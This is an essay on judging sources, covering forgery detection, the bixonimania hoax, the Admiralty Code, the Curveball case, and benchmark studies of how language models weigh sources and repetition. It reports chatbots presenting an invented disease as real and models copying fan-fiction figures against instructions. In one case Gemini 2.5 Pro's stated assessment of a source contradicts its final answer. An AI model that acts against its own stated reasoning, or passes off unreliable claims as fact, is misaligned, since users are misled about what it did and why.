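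Paananen's most striking example concerns Hippias of Elis, who compiled a list of Olympic victors in the fifth century BC. Scholars disagree about how much of it he made up. In a 2014 study, Javier Martínez treated Hippias as a master forger and interpreted the list's features accordingly, though an honest list could have had all of them. Martínez reasoned that Hippias cited no sources because he wanted to avoid exposure, and included some real winners to gain readers' trust. The first Olympics after the battle of Thermopylae followed 75 earlier ones held every four years, a span of 300 years, and Martínez took this as a deliberate reference to the 300 Spartans who died there. He even counted the lack of agreement about the forgery as a sign of Hippias's skill.

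Sayings such as "too good to be true" have the same problem. Gilbert Bagnani, an archaeologist, complained in 1960 that scholars called some objects fake because they resembled many others, and other objects fake because they resembled none. The Dead Sea Scrolls, which are genuine, seemed too good to be true at first, and some scholars doubted them well into the 1950s.

A suspicious reader of the warehouse report could say that a forger would add an exact time, 03:17, to sound convincing. If the report had given no time, the same reader could say that a forger would stay vague to avoid being caught. Since the reader would take either version as confirmation, neither is evidence of forgery.

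A story about a forger can suggest how likely a feature is in a forgery, but a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how likely it is in a genuine document. The earlier comparison between an honest writer and a fabricator of the warehouse report also involved imagining a forger, but it assigned each detail a probability for both kinds of writer.

Describing how a forger could have worked can still answer a claim that forgery is impossible. Defenders of the papyrus about Jesus's wife argued that ink in its damaged areas couldn't be modern. Gesine Schenke Robinson, a specialist in Coptic texts, replied that a forger could have folded loose fibres over fresh letters. This answered their argument by explaining how modern ink could have got there, but it wasn't evidence of forgery, because real damage to an ancient text could produce the same result.

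Paananen recommends constrained criteria, his term for tests that can't support both a conclusion and its opposite. Any test of a suspect document must be one it could pass. For example, he cites research on copying, which suggests that when two prose narratives share at least sixteen consecutive words, one was probably a source for the other. This test would work badly on charters because clerks used the same long formulas in thousands of them.

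Supposed Dead Sea Scroll fragments show the value of a test that a genuine document can pass. In 2017 the scholar Kipp Davis listed suspicious features of fragments that private collectors had recently bought. They were small and dark, the writing was crude, and one had a mark that looked like a note sign from a 1937 printed edition of the Hebrew Bible. Paananen thought Davis was probably right, but pointed out that nobody had established how much weight each feature deserved. In 2020 investigators working for the Museum of the Bible in Washington reported that all sixteen of its fragments were modern forgeries, because ink had run into old cracks in the skin and lay on top of mineral deposits. A genuine fragment could have passed that test, since an ancient scribe would have written on the skin before it cracked.

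The drawback of this requirement is that a good enough forgery will pass every available test, and many documents offer nothing to test. A reader may still have reason to withhold belief from such a document, for example because most objects sold without a provenance in the same market are fakes. But that is a fact about the market and applies equally to the genuine objects in it, so it doesn't justify treating every peculiarity of a particular document as the work of a forger.

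### Bixonimania

The papers about bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team invented in 2024, were unusually easy to expose by internal criticism. The team posted them as preprints, which appear online before other scientists review them. Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that chatbots had presented the condition as real and that researchers had cited the papers.

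The team gave the papers many marks of a credible source. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the plan required a fake university and a fake researcher, because people rank universities and individual researchers highly as sources. The papers also contained precise numbers. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), put the condition's frequency at about 1 in 90,000 people and described software that detected it with 92% accuracy. Its results and its authors are invented, and the lead author's name means roughly "lying loser".

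The second paper, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial in which people spent up to twelve hours a day under a lamp for four weeks. Their pigmentation rose by 15%, and the comparison group's rose by less than 2%. The *p*-value was below 0.001, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance alone. A careful reader could have found many reasons to disbelieve the paper.

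| What the second paper contains | What is wrong | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| "Fifty made-up individuals" as participants | It admits the invention | Nothing but the text |
| Eyelid ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 that start at an average of 7 and rise by 3 | The average would reach 10, so everyone would have to give the top score | Arithmetic |
| "Blue" light with wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres | This range runs from green to red | Basic physics |
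| Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z | The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, numbered I to VI | A quick search |
| Funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for "advanced trickery" | Sideshow Bob is a character in *The Simpsons* | Popular culture |

These clues aren't equally strong. A genuine paper can contain a joke, as when the physicist Jack Hetherington published real results in *Physical Review Letters* in 1975 with his cat as co-author. The strange funding is therefore a reason to read on carefully, while "made-up individuals" is a plain statement that the participants didn't exist.

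It is harder to say which clues the chatbots missed. Stokel-Walker quoted answers that Copilot and Gemini gave in April 2024. The first blog post about bixonimania appeared on 16 March, the first preprint on 26 April and the second on 6 May. The April answers can't have come from the second preprint, and any answer before 26 April probably came from the blog posts. The answers show that chatbots accepted a condition with almost no support, but not that they had read about made-up participants and ignored that clue.

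A chatbot that found the second preprint later might also have used only its abstract, which includes the wrong wavelengths and the impossible skin types but not the admission that the participants were made up. A system that reads only summaries will miss warnings further down, even if it would have interpreted them correctly.

The chatbots didn't always suggest bixonimania first. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when a user described pink eyelids, the chatbots began with real possibilities such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after the user had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Few real conditions link pink eyelids to blue light, so there were few other diagnoses left to suggest.

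Human experts made the same mistake with the full text available to them. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus*, examined 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. It called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. The preprint's title, which appeared in the reference list, contained a clue because it described the trial as having "an r-BS design".

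Banchhor and colleagues probably missed that bixonimania was invented because it fitted their own results. They had found that average screen time rose from about 3.1 hours in mild cases to 6.6 hours in severe ones, and bixonimania offered an explanation. But the preprint described a pink hue, whereas they defined their patients' condition as brown or dark brown, and their table of colours included no pink. Comparing the two descriptions would have exposed the mismatch, even to someone who knew nothing about the hoax.

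Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made bixonimania more credible to the chatbots because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison without the citation. The article added no independent evidence, because none of the 250 patients had a diagnosis of bixonimania and the sentence about it relied only on the preprint.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. On 10 April, three days after Stokel-Walker's report, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, which had been online for 23 months. It gave "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason.

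NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public, and bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article that calls it a fake disease. But a chatbot can now get the answer right by repeating the news coverage, without detecting anything wrong with the papers. To find out whether current models have become better at internal criticism, researchers would have to test them on a new fabrication that nobody has exposed.

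## Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services receive a constant stream of reports and need a quick way to show how far to trust each one. Many grade the source with a letter and the information with a number. A report marked B2, for example, comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

### The Admiralty Code

The scheme takes its name from the British Admiralty, whose Naval Intelligence Division developed it around the time of the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who worked there, credited it to the division's director, John Godfrey. The US Army and NATO later adopted versions with slightly different wording. These are the labels that the US Army used in the early 1970s:

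| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

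The letter depends mainly on how often the source has been right before, and the number depends on the content of the report. Later manuals reserve 1 for information that independent sources confirm, and assign 2 to 5 according to how logical the information is and how well it agrees with what the service already knows.

The officer who grades a report is supposed to judge the letter (the source's reliability) and the number (the information's credibility) separately. This makes sense because a habitual liar can report a real fire, and a careful observer can make a mistake.

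### Grading the warehouse report

Suppose that a newspaper editor in another town grades the report of the warehouse fire. The editor has confirmed the company's name, the address and the rain, but has no other information about the fire. The grades depend on who sent the report:

| Sender | The fire | The alarm at 03:17 |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous email account | F3 | F6 |
| A local reporter whose past stories were usually right | B3 | B6 |
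| Someone who has sent the editor several invented stories | E3 | E6 |

The fire report gets a 3 each time because the story makes sense and agrees with the little the editor could check. Raising it to a 2 when the trusted reporter sends it would count the reporter's record twice, since the B already reflects that record.

If the fire brigade then independently confirms the fire, the number becomes 1 no matter who sent the report. The hoaxer's report of a fire would be E1. The alarm time would stay at 6, because the brigade said nothing about it. A single grade for the whole document would hide this difference, so the code works best when the editor grades each claim separately.

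A source gets an E if it has a bad record and an F if it has no record that the editor can judge. A claim gets a 5 if other information contradicts it and a 6 if there is nothing to compare it with. A reader who treats F6 as E5 counts missing evidence as evidence against the report, as ChatGPT did when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

Trained officers seem to make this mistake too. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains to estimate one of a report's two grades when given only the other. Ten captains treated the two grades as unrelated. On average, the other 27 gave a report from an F source a 40% chance of being a 4 or a 5, but only a 20% chance of being a 1 or a 2. Perhaps they read F as worse than E because it comes after E on the scale.

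### How officers assign the grades

In practice, officers usually give a source and its information matching grades. Samet describes an army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports were graded. Of the grades given, 87% were matched pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 74% were B2.

An officer can give matching grades without being careless. If the officer knows nothing about a claim except who made it, the best estimate of its truth is how often that source is right. Reliable sources also give true information more often, so the two grades should correlate across a large set of reports. But when they match this closely, the number adds little information beyond the letter.

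B2 may be popular more because it protects the officers who give it. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis for Canada's defence department, called it the "accountability sweet spot" in a 2019 article. A B2 suggests that the information is worth reading, but the officer won't look foolish if the information turns out to be wrong.

Instructions don't seem to help much. In a second study that Samet describes, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's official answer about half the time when they graded information, but much less often when they graded sources. A flow chart that led them through the decision did not improve their grading.

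### How readers interpret the grades

Samet also tested how the captains, who were near the end of a course for military intelligence officers, interpreted grades that someone else had assigned. Samet asked them to suppose that a report warned of an attack on their camp, and to estimate the probability of the attack for each pair of grades. The table gives some of their average estimates.

| | Source A | Source C | Source E |
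|---|---|---|---|
| Information 1 | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| Information 3 | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| Information 5 | 38% | 25% | 14% |

The number affected the captains' estimates more than the letter did. Lowering the number by one step had about as much effect as lowering the letter by two. In another task, the captains chose which of two camps the enemy would attack. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. They followed the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% of the time when they repeated the task two weeks later.

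The captains largely agreed on how to order the pairs, but not on what the words meant. One captain took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance of being true, while another took it to mean 80%, and "possibly true" had the same range. An officer who writes C3 may therefore have a very different probability in mind from the officer who reads it.

Individual captains also contradicted themselves. A captain might choose an A3 report over a C1 report in the task about the camps, then give the C1 report a higher probability. Samet compared the two tasks and found that a third of the answers were inconsistent or ambiguous, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*. An answer was ambiguous if the captain chose one report over another but gave both the same probability. This is a smaller fault, since a captain who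 thought two reports equally probable still had to pick one.

Kelly and colleagues ran a similar test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Each person saw six pairs of grades, including A1, A5, E1 and E5, with no report attached. They rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy a piece of information with those grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

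This time the letter and the number had about equal influence. On a 0-to-1 measure of effect size, the letter scored 0.51 and the number 0.48 among the analysts, and 0.27 and 0.26 among the public. Samet's captains may have relied more on the number because they had a concrete event to think about. The wording may also have mattered, because Samet's scale described a 1 as "confirmed by other sources", whereas Kelly and colleagues used "completely credible", which doesn't imply any confirmation.

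The wording of the question also affected which grade the analysts relied on. They rated A5 information as more trustworthy than E1 information, but slightly less likely to be accurate. Both questions were about the information, but the word "trustworthy" seems to have made them think of the source. Whether they said they would use the information depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was.

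It is less clear whether conflicting grades make people's judgements unstable. In 2023 Mandel and three colleagues asked small groups of analysts to rate the same pairs of grades twice, and found that the ratings changed less when the two grades agreed. But their measure tended to show less change near the ends of the scale, where ratings of the matching pairs A1 and E5 usually fall. A change from 98 to 94 out of 100 looks small, but it triples the remaining doubt from 2 to 6.

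With a measure that was stricter about such changes, Kelly and colleagues found that ratings were steadiest for partly conflicting pairs such as A3 and C1. Among the analysts, matched pairs were the least steady. They then applied the new measure to the 2023 data, which came from 57 people:

| Grades | Example | Average error in the 2023 data |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | A1 | 0.30 |
| Partly conflicting | A3 | 0.20 |
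| Strongly conflicting | A5 | 0.23 |

The original finding therefore depended on how the researchers measured error. It may still be partly right. When Kelly and colleagues compared only pairs with middling average ratings, the matched pair C3 had an error of 0.16, versus 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant.

Experience made little difference to most of these results. This may be because the analysts weren't experts in this particular task, as only 62% of them said they knew the two scales.

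### What the grades leave unclear

Irwin and Mandel argue that a single letter covers too many different things. A source may be dependable about troop movements and ignorant about politics, or may have seen one event and heard about another from a cousin. They suggest that analysts ask more specific questions, such as:

- Did the source have access to the information, and the expertise to understand it?
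- Did the source see the event or hear about it from someone else?
- What does the source expect us to want to hear?
- How might the report have changed as people passed it on?

*From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of a person with a reliability of 0.9 who passes on information from someone with a reliability of 0.5. The reliability of the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. An officer who grades only the person who delivered the report will rate it twice as reliable as it is.

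A source may also claim to speak for a network of informants. In Graham Greene's novel *Our Man in Havana*, a vacuum-cleaner salesman invents his agents and collects their pay. Tucker warns that an analyst who doesn't check that such a network exists may mistake one person's story for the agreement of many.

Tucker's main objection is that the code never combines its two grades. In Tucker's interpretation, the number resembles a prior probability, which is how likely the claim was before the report arrived. The letter resembles a likelihood, which is how probable the report would be if the claim were true. Bayes' theorem combines them:

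probability of the claim after the report = prior × likelihood / probability of receiving the report at all.

The last term includes the chance of receiving the report even if the claim is false, and neither grade gives it. Suppose that the editor thinks there is a 30% chance that a fire broke out at the warehouse. The source would report a fire 80% of the time if there was one, and 10% of the time if there wasn't. The probability of a fire after the report is

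0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%.

If the source would report a fire 40% of the time when there wasn't one, the probability of a fire falls to about 46%. The fire goes from probable to slightly improbable, even though the prior and the likelihood are the same in both cases.

Analysts can also go wrong by considering only how reliable the source is or only how plausible the information is. Tucker thinks that some of them believed trusted sources about Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories without asking how plausible the laboratories were. Israeli intelligence made the opposite mistake in 1973. It already thought an Egyptian attack unlikely, so it ignored human sources who warned that Egypt was planning one. The code could encourage this second mistake. Under NATO's 2003 rules, a report that contradicts earlier reports can get a 5, so a true warning of something new may look improbable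 when it is most useful.

Tucker's other objection is that the numbers mix coherence with corroboration. Grades 2 to 5 depend largely on coherence, meaning how well a claim fits what the service already believes, while grade 1 requires corroboration from an independent source. Someone inventing a story can easily make it fit existing beliefs, but would struggle to get an independent witness to confirm it. Putting both on one scale makes corroboration look like a slightly better kind of fit.

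Tucker adds that corroboration belongs in the probability after the evidence and never in the prior. This seems too strict. If the fire brigade confirmed the fire on Monday and an anonymous report arrives on Tuesday, the editor should think the fire likely before reading the report. The brigade's statement can go into the prior for the anonymous report, as long as the editor doesn't count it again afterwards.

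### The case for two grades

Samet recommended replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true. A statement such as "the probability that the enemy will attack this camp is 70%" leaves less room for misunderstanding than "B2". Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale, and 24 said they couldn't truly judge the source and the information independently.

A single probability doesn't show how much of it depends on the source, which matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose an editor gives each of two reports a 50% chance of being true. The first is a surprising claim from an excellent source, and its probability was 5% before the source reported it. The second is an ordinary claim from a source whose reports don't make a claim any more or less likely, so its probability was 50% all along. If both sources later admit that they made their stories up without knowing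 anything, the first claim should drop back to 5% and the second should stay at 50%. An editor who had recorded only the two probabilities wouldn't know which one to change.

Separate source grades also make it easier to correct mistakes. When a service learns that a source has been lying, it can find every report from that source and grade it again. Samet accepted this point and wanted services to keep a record of each source's reliability, even if they sent readers only one number. It may be best to give readers a probability and the reasons for it.

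A grader could also describe the source and the information in words with clearer meanings. Kelly and colleagues mention a scheme by Icard that classes a source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and its information as true, indeterminate or false. Under this scheme, the guard who turns "about a quarter past three" into 03:17 would count as imprecise and a hoaxer who invents the guard as dishonest, while the Admiralty Code could give both a D. Kelly and colleagues suggest comparing such schemes with the code in future experiments.

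### Curveball

Curveball, an Iraqi defector, shows how a report can seem well supported when it depends on one unproven source. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had worked on trucks that carried equipment for making biological weapons. The BND passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. In 2005, a presidential commission on the failures of American intelligence about Iraq, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that the agency had circulated nearly 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001.

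Under the Admiralty Code, Curveball should have started with an F because he was a new source. A source earns a better letter when other evidence shows that past reports were true, and 100 unconfirmed reports from one person provide no such evidence. The Americans also had little chance to judge him themselves, since the BND wouldn't let them question him and only one American official met him before the war.

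His information could have received a 2 or a 3. Mobile laboratories were technically possible, and they fitted what the agencies already believed. Tucker notes that the agencies had good initial reasons for suspicion, because Iraq had already used chemical weapons against Iran and the Kurds. But these reasons supported only the general claim that Iraq had banned weapons, not the specific claim that it had put laboratories on trucks. A grade of "probably true" based on consistency could easily have hidden that difference.

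In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, described the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council. He cited an eyewitness (Curveball) and three other sources, so the information seemed to deserve a 1. But the commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concluded in May 2002 that one of the three, an Iraqi major, was a fabricator. The agency had issued a warning but had not withdrawn his reports, and the people who later used them missed the warning. In October 2003 another of the three contradicted his own earlier account.

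Curveball's story had also failed a check. He had described trucks driving in and out of a particular building, but satellite pictures showed a wall blocking the route. Analysts explained the wall as Iraqi deception. Iraq did try to deceive satellites, so this was possible. But if analysts would have counted an open route as confirmation, dismissing a blocked one as a trick meant that no picture could count against the story.

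In autumn 2002 a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be making things up. Powell's speech still relied on his claims. After the invasion, American investigators learned that he had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the trucks. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, and in 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had invented the story.

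Better use of the code might have helped. An F beside each of Curveball's reports would have reminded readers that nobody had established his reliability. An E beside every report from the Iraqi major would have removed one of the apparent confirmations. But readers would still have had to look at the grades, and the agency's warning about the major shows how easily people can miss that kind of label.

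Tracing where the reports came from would have been more useful than adding up their grades. Tucker argues that many of the general claims about Iraq's weapons came originally from Western-based opposition groups, which wanted a foreign invasion. Several such sources might deserve different letter grades, but they would share a motive, and the grading code has no place to record that.

### Precision and the cost of invention

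The Admiralty Code also has no grade for how precise a claim is. A guard rated B could report that "the alarm rang at night" or that "the alarm rang at 03:17", but will be right less often about the exact minute. A letter based on the guard's overall record would be too low for the first claim and far too high for the second.

If an independent witness confirms both the fire and the 412 drums, both claims get a grade of 1, even though a match on an exact number is much stronger evidence.

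The code also leaves out how easily someone could have invented the report. An 18-page technical paper from an unknown sender gets an F whether it would have taken a week to fake or a few minutes. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of a false report from 10% to 40% lowered the probability of a fire from 77% to 46%. Easier text generation could cause a similar change without affecting the sender's letter or the claim's number. Ease of faking should matter less for a source with a long and recent record, as long as the report really came from that source.

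An analyst could partly make up for this by adding a short note beside the grade on how exact the claim is, how the source could know it, and how hard it would be to invent. For the alarm in the anonymous warehouse report, the note might read, "F6. The time is exact to the minute, but nothing shows where it came from, and it would be easy to invent."

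## How language models weigh who said it and how often

Under the Admiralty Code, officers are supposed to judge a source separately from its information. Researchers can test how language models treat sources by showing them conflicting claims about people and places that don't exist. If the claims are equally plausible, a model's consistent preference must come from something else in the prompt, such as who made each claim, how often that source has been right, or how many times the claim appears.

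### Kinds of source

In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Each pair was two tables describing the same fictional person, building or event but differing in one value, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals, and asked each model for that value.

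They measured a model's source preference as

P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named),

where P(A) is the probability that the model picks the value in table A rather than the one in table B. Suppose one table says the warehouse held 412 drums and the other says 380, and that a model gives each a 50% probability when it sees no sources. If the probability of 412 rises to 70% once the prompt attributes 412 to a fire inspectorate and 380 to a social media user, the preference for the inspectorate is 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for the number itself. Every pair also appeared in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

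All 13 models favoured claims with a named source over claims without one, and 11 favoured both government and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. Across the models, government ranked first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

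This order is a reasonable default, but it can be wrong. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A source's name may also be false, since anyone can type "Fire Inspectorate" at the top of a document. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models change how much weight they give a message based on its claimed source, even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim.

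When the prompt named no sources, the models had no good reason to choose either value. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", but only Qwen2.5 32B gave it an average probability above 50%. Several models gave it less than 3%.

### Text that a model should ignore

Models don't always favor the sources they rate as more credible. Schuster and colleagues also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing it any conflicting facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer was the reverse of the preference it had shown when choosing between facts.

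Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined this problem with documents that a careful reader would set aside. SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of reliable sources, such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and unreliable ones, such as fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories. Each document came with a web address or a label showing its supposed source. The test has three tasks:

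- **Ignoring dubious sources:** the only document that answers the question is unreliable, so the model should say "I don't know".
- **Resolving contradictions:** a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
- **Active filtering:** the model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out any fact that appears only in the unreliable one.

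In every task, the prompt told the model to judge the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction. If a task also included a reliable document, it was in the style of *Britannica*.

| Model | Ignoring dubious sources | Resolving contradictions | Active filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
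| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

Three of the models almost always copied a figure from a short story when nothing else answered the question. They did much better when a reliable document gave a different figure, so they could evidently tell the two kinds of source apart. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, generally did best, perhaps because they could assess each source first.

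Even then, a model could fail to apply its own assessment of a source. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is creative writing and not a factual source. It still wrote in the final text that the agency might run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which only the fan fiction had mentioned.

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on the first task, but the second counts that answer as a failure. Ahdritz and Kleiman also ran the second task on pairs of real news articles into which they had inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time, mostly by declining to answer. When they asked it to explain, its explanation described the Reuters article as more trustworthy, but it still didn't use the Reuters answer.

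Newer models have replaced all of those in the SMeL Test. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of later ones in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, covering 13 models, the newest being GPT-5. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a real news site had given a particular figure, and asked again.

The site's reliability had almost no effect on how far the models changed their answers. Its popularity had about twice as much effect, though this was small too. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards correct figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues varied the accuracy of the figures independently of the sites' reliability, so the reliable sites' figures were no more accurate in this experiment. The models had no information showing this, so they still had reason to give reliable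 sites more weight.

### A source's record

A source's past accuracy is usually more informative than its type. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used 500 fictional scenarios to test whether 13 models could identify the source with the better record and, separately, whether the record affected their answers.

In one scenario, the question is whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Two observers disagree. Seven of one observer's eight earlier reports turned out to be right, compared with four of the other's. The model gets one request asking who has the better record and a separate one asking which location has better support. Zhang and colleagues then swap the two records, leave everything else the same and ask again. The effect of the swap is

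P(B when B's source has the better record) − P(B when A's source has the better record),

where A and B are the two possible answers. An effect of 100 points means that the model always sides with the better record, while zero means that the swap makes no overall difference.

The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column comes from a related test comparing reports based on separate observations with reports all based on the same observation.

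| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |

Qwen3.8-27B nearly always identified the source with the better record, but it didn't change its choice when the records were swapped. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always followed it. Records had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices, but whether reports were independent had a large effect. Both affected Claude Opus 4.7's choices. GPT-6 Sol may have scored low for independence because it followed the sources' records so closely in that test that little else could affect its answer.

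Because the evidence in these unresolved cases doesn't establish where the binder is, Zhang and colleagues didn't mark any choice as correct and instead measured how the model's choice changed when the evidence changed. An observer who is right seven times out of eight can still be wrong this time. The reports also describe an earlier time than the question asks about, so someone could have moved the binder since.

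Swapping the sources' records should still reverse a good reader's choice, as it did for GPT-6 Sol. When there are only two possible answers, a report from a source that is right half the time is no evidence for either. If the other evidence is balanced, the odds are therefore 7 to 1 in favour of the better source's answer.

In other cases, an additional record from a trusted source settled the matter, so there was a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 96.8% of the time, and the other three models in the table gave it every time. A test that included only such cases would have missed most of the differences between the models.

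The open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B, ran without reasoning, while the commercial ones used their providers' settings. This difference may explain part of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol. Zhang and colleagues found that written instructions could make two earlier Qwen models respond much more strongly to records.

A model that can identify the better of two unequal records may still fail to recognize when two records are equal. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 said the records were equal in 4.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 31.7%, and GPT-6 Sol in 99%.

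### Repetition mistaken for corroboration

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses the example to warn against counting the same evidence twice. Language models can make this mistake when a prompt repeats a claim.

Schuster and colleagues tested this by giving models one government table and a conflicting claim from social media, a source most of the models had ranked lower. They presented the social media claim in three ways and measured how much the models' preferences changed compared with seeing it once.

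| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift | Claim the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 points | Government |

Repeating one user's table reversed the models' preference, even though the repetition added no evidence. Attributing a single table to two users had much less effect, although a second user might have provided independent evidence. The models seem to have responded mainly to how often the text appeared. The same thing happened when the repeated claim had no source. Schuster and colleagues later reduced this effect in one small model by fine-tuning it.

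Newer models may be less susceptible. Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of showing a model the same message twice, having a second person pass on the same observation, and having that person report a separate observation. Each column in the table shows how much further the model's choice changed at that step.

| Model | Same message again | Second person, same observation | Second person, separate observation |
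|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 points | 8.3 points | 20.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 points | 1.3 points | 75.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 points | 9.7 points | 27.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 points | −1.3 points | 42.3 points |

All four models responded most to a separate observation. GPT-5.4 came closest to ignoring the copies, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave them some weight. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol in the opposite direction from a separate observation. This is also a mistake, because repeating a message doesn't make it less likely to be true. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* likewise reports that most models it covers heavily discount exact repetitions.

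### Copies in the news

News articles often repeat one another in ways that are not obvious. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matching pairs, 52 came from the same news agency story and 40 from newspapers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

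They also tested whether models treat such copies as confirmation. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. One version included a note that all the reports were reprints of a single news agency story. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three differently worded reports |
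|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copies made a large difference to the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of reports. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Copies made no statistically significant difference to the Gemini models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any claim from a single report.

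Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have overreacted to the note. Three reprints of one story provide about as much evidence as one report, so its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%. Instead it fell to zero, and the model called 90% of the claims false. When Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", it chose that for every claim. The note had evidently made it cautious, and it mostly answered "false" when it had to choose between true and false. Because the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, the note would have led it to reject true claims too.

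Removing copies before a model sees them can help, but rewording makes copies hard to find. Software that compares the text of articles caught 92% of reprints with light edits, but none of the 600 versions rewritten by three language models. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, which checks how many of the names in a report don't appear in an earlier, similar one. A report with few new names is probably a rewrite.

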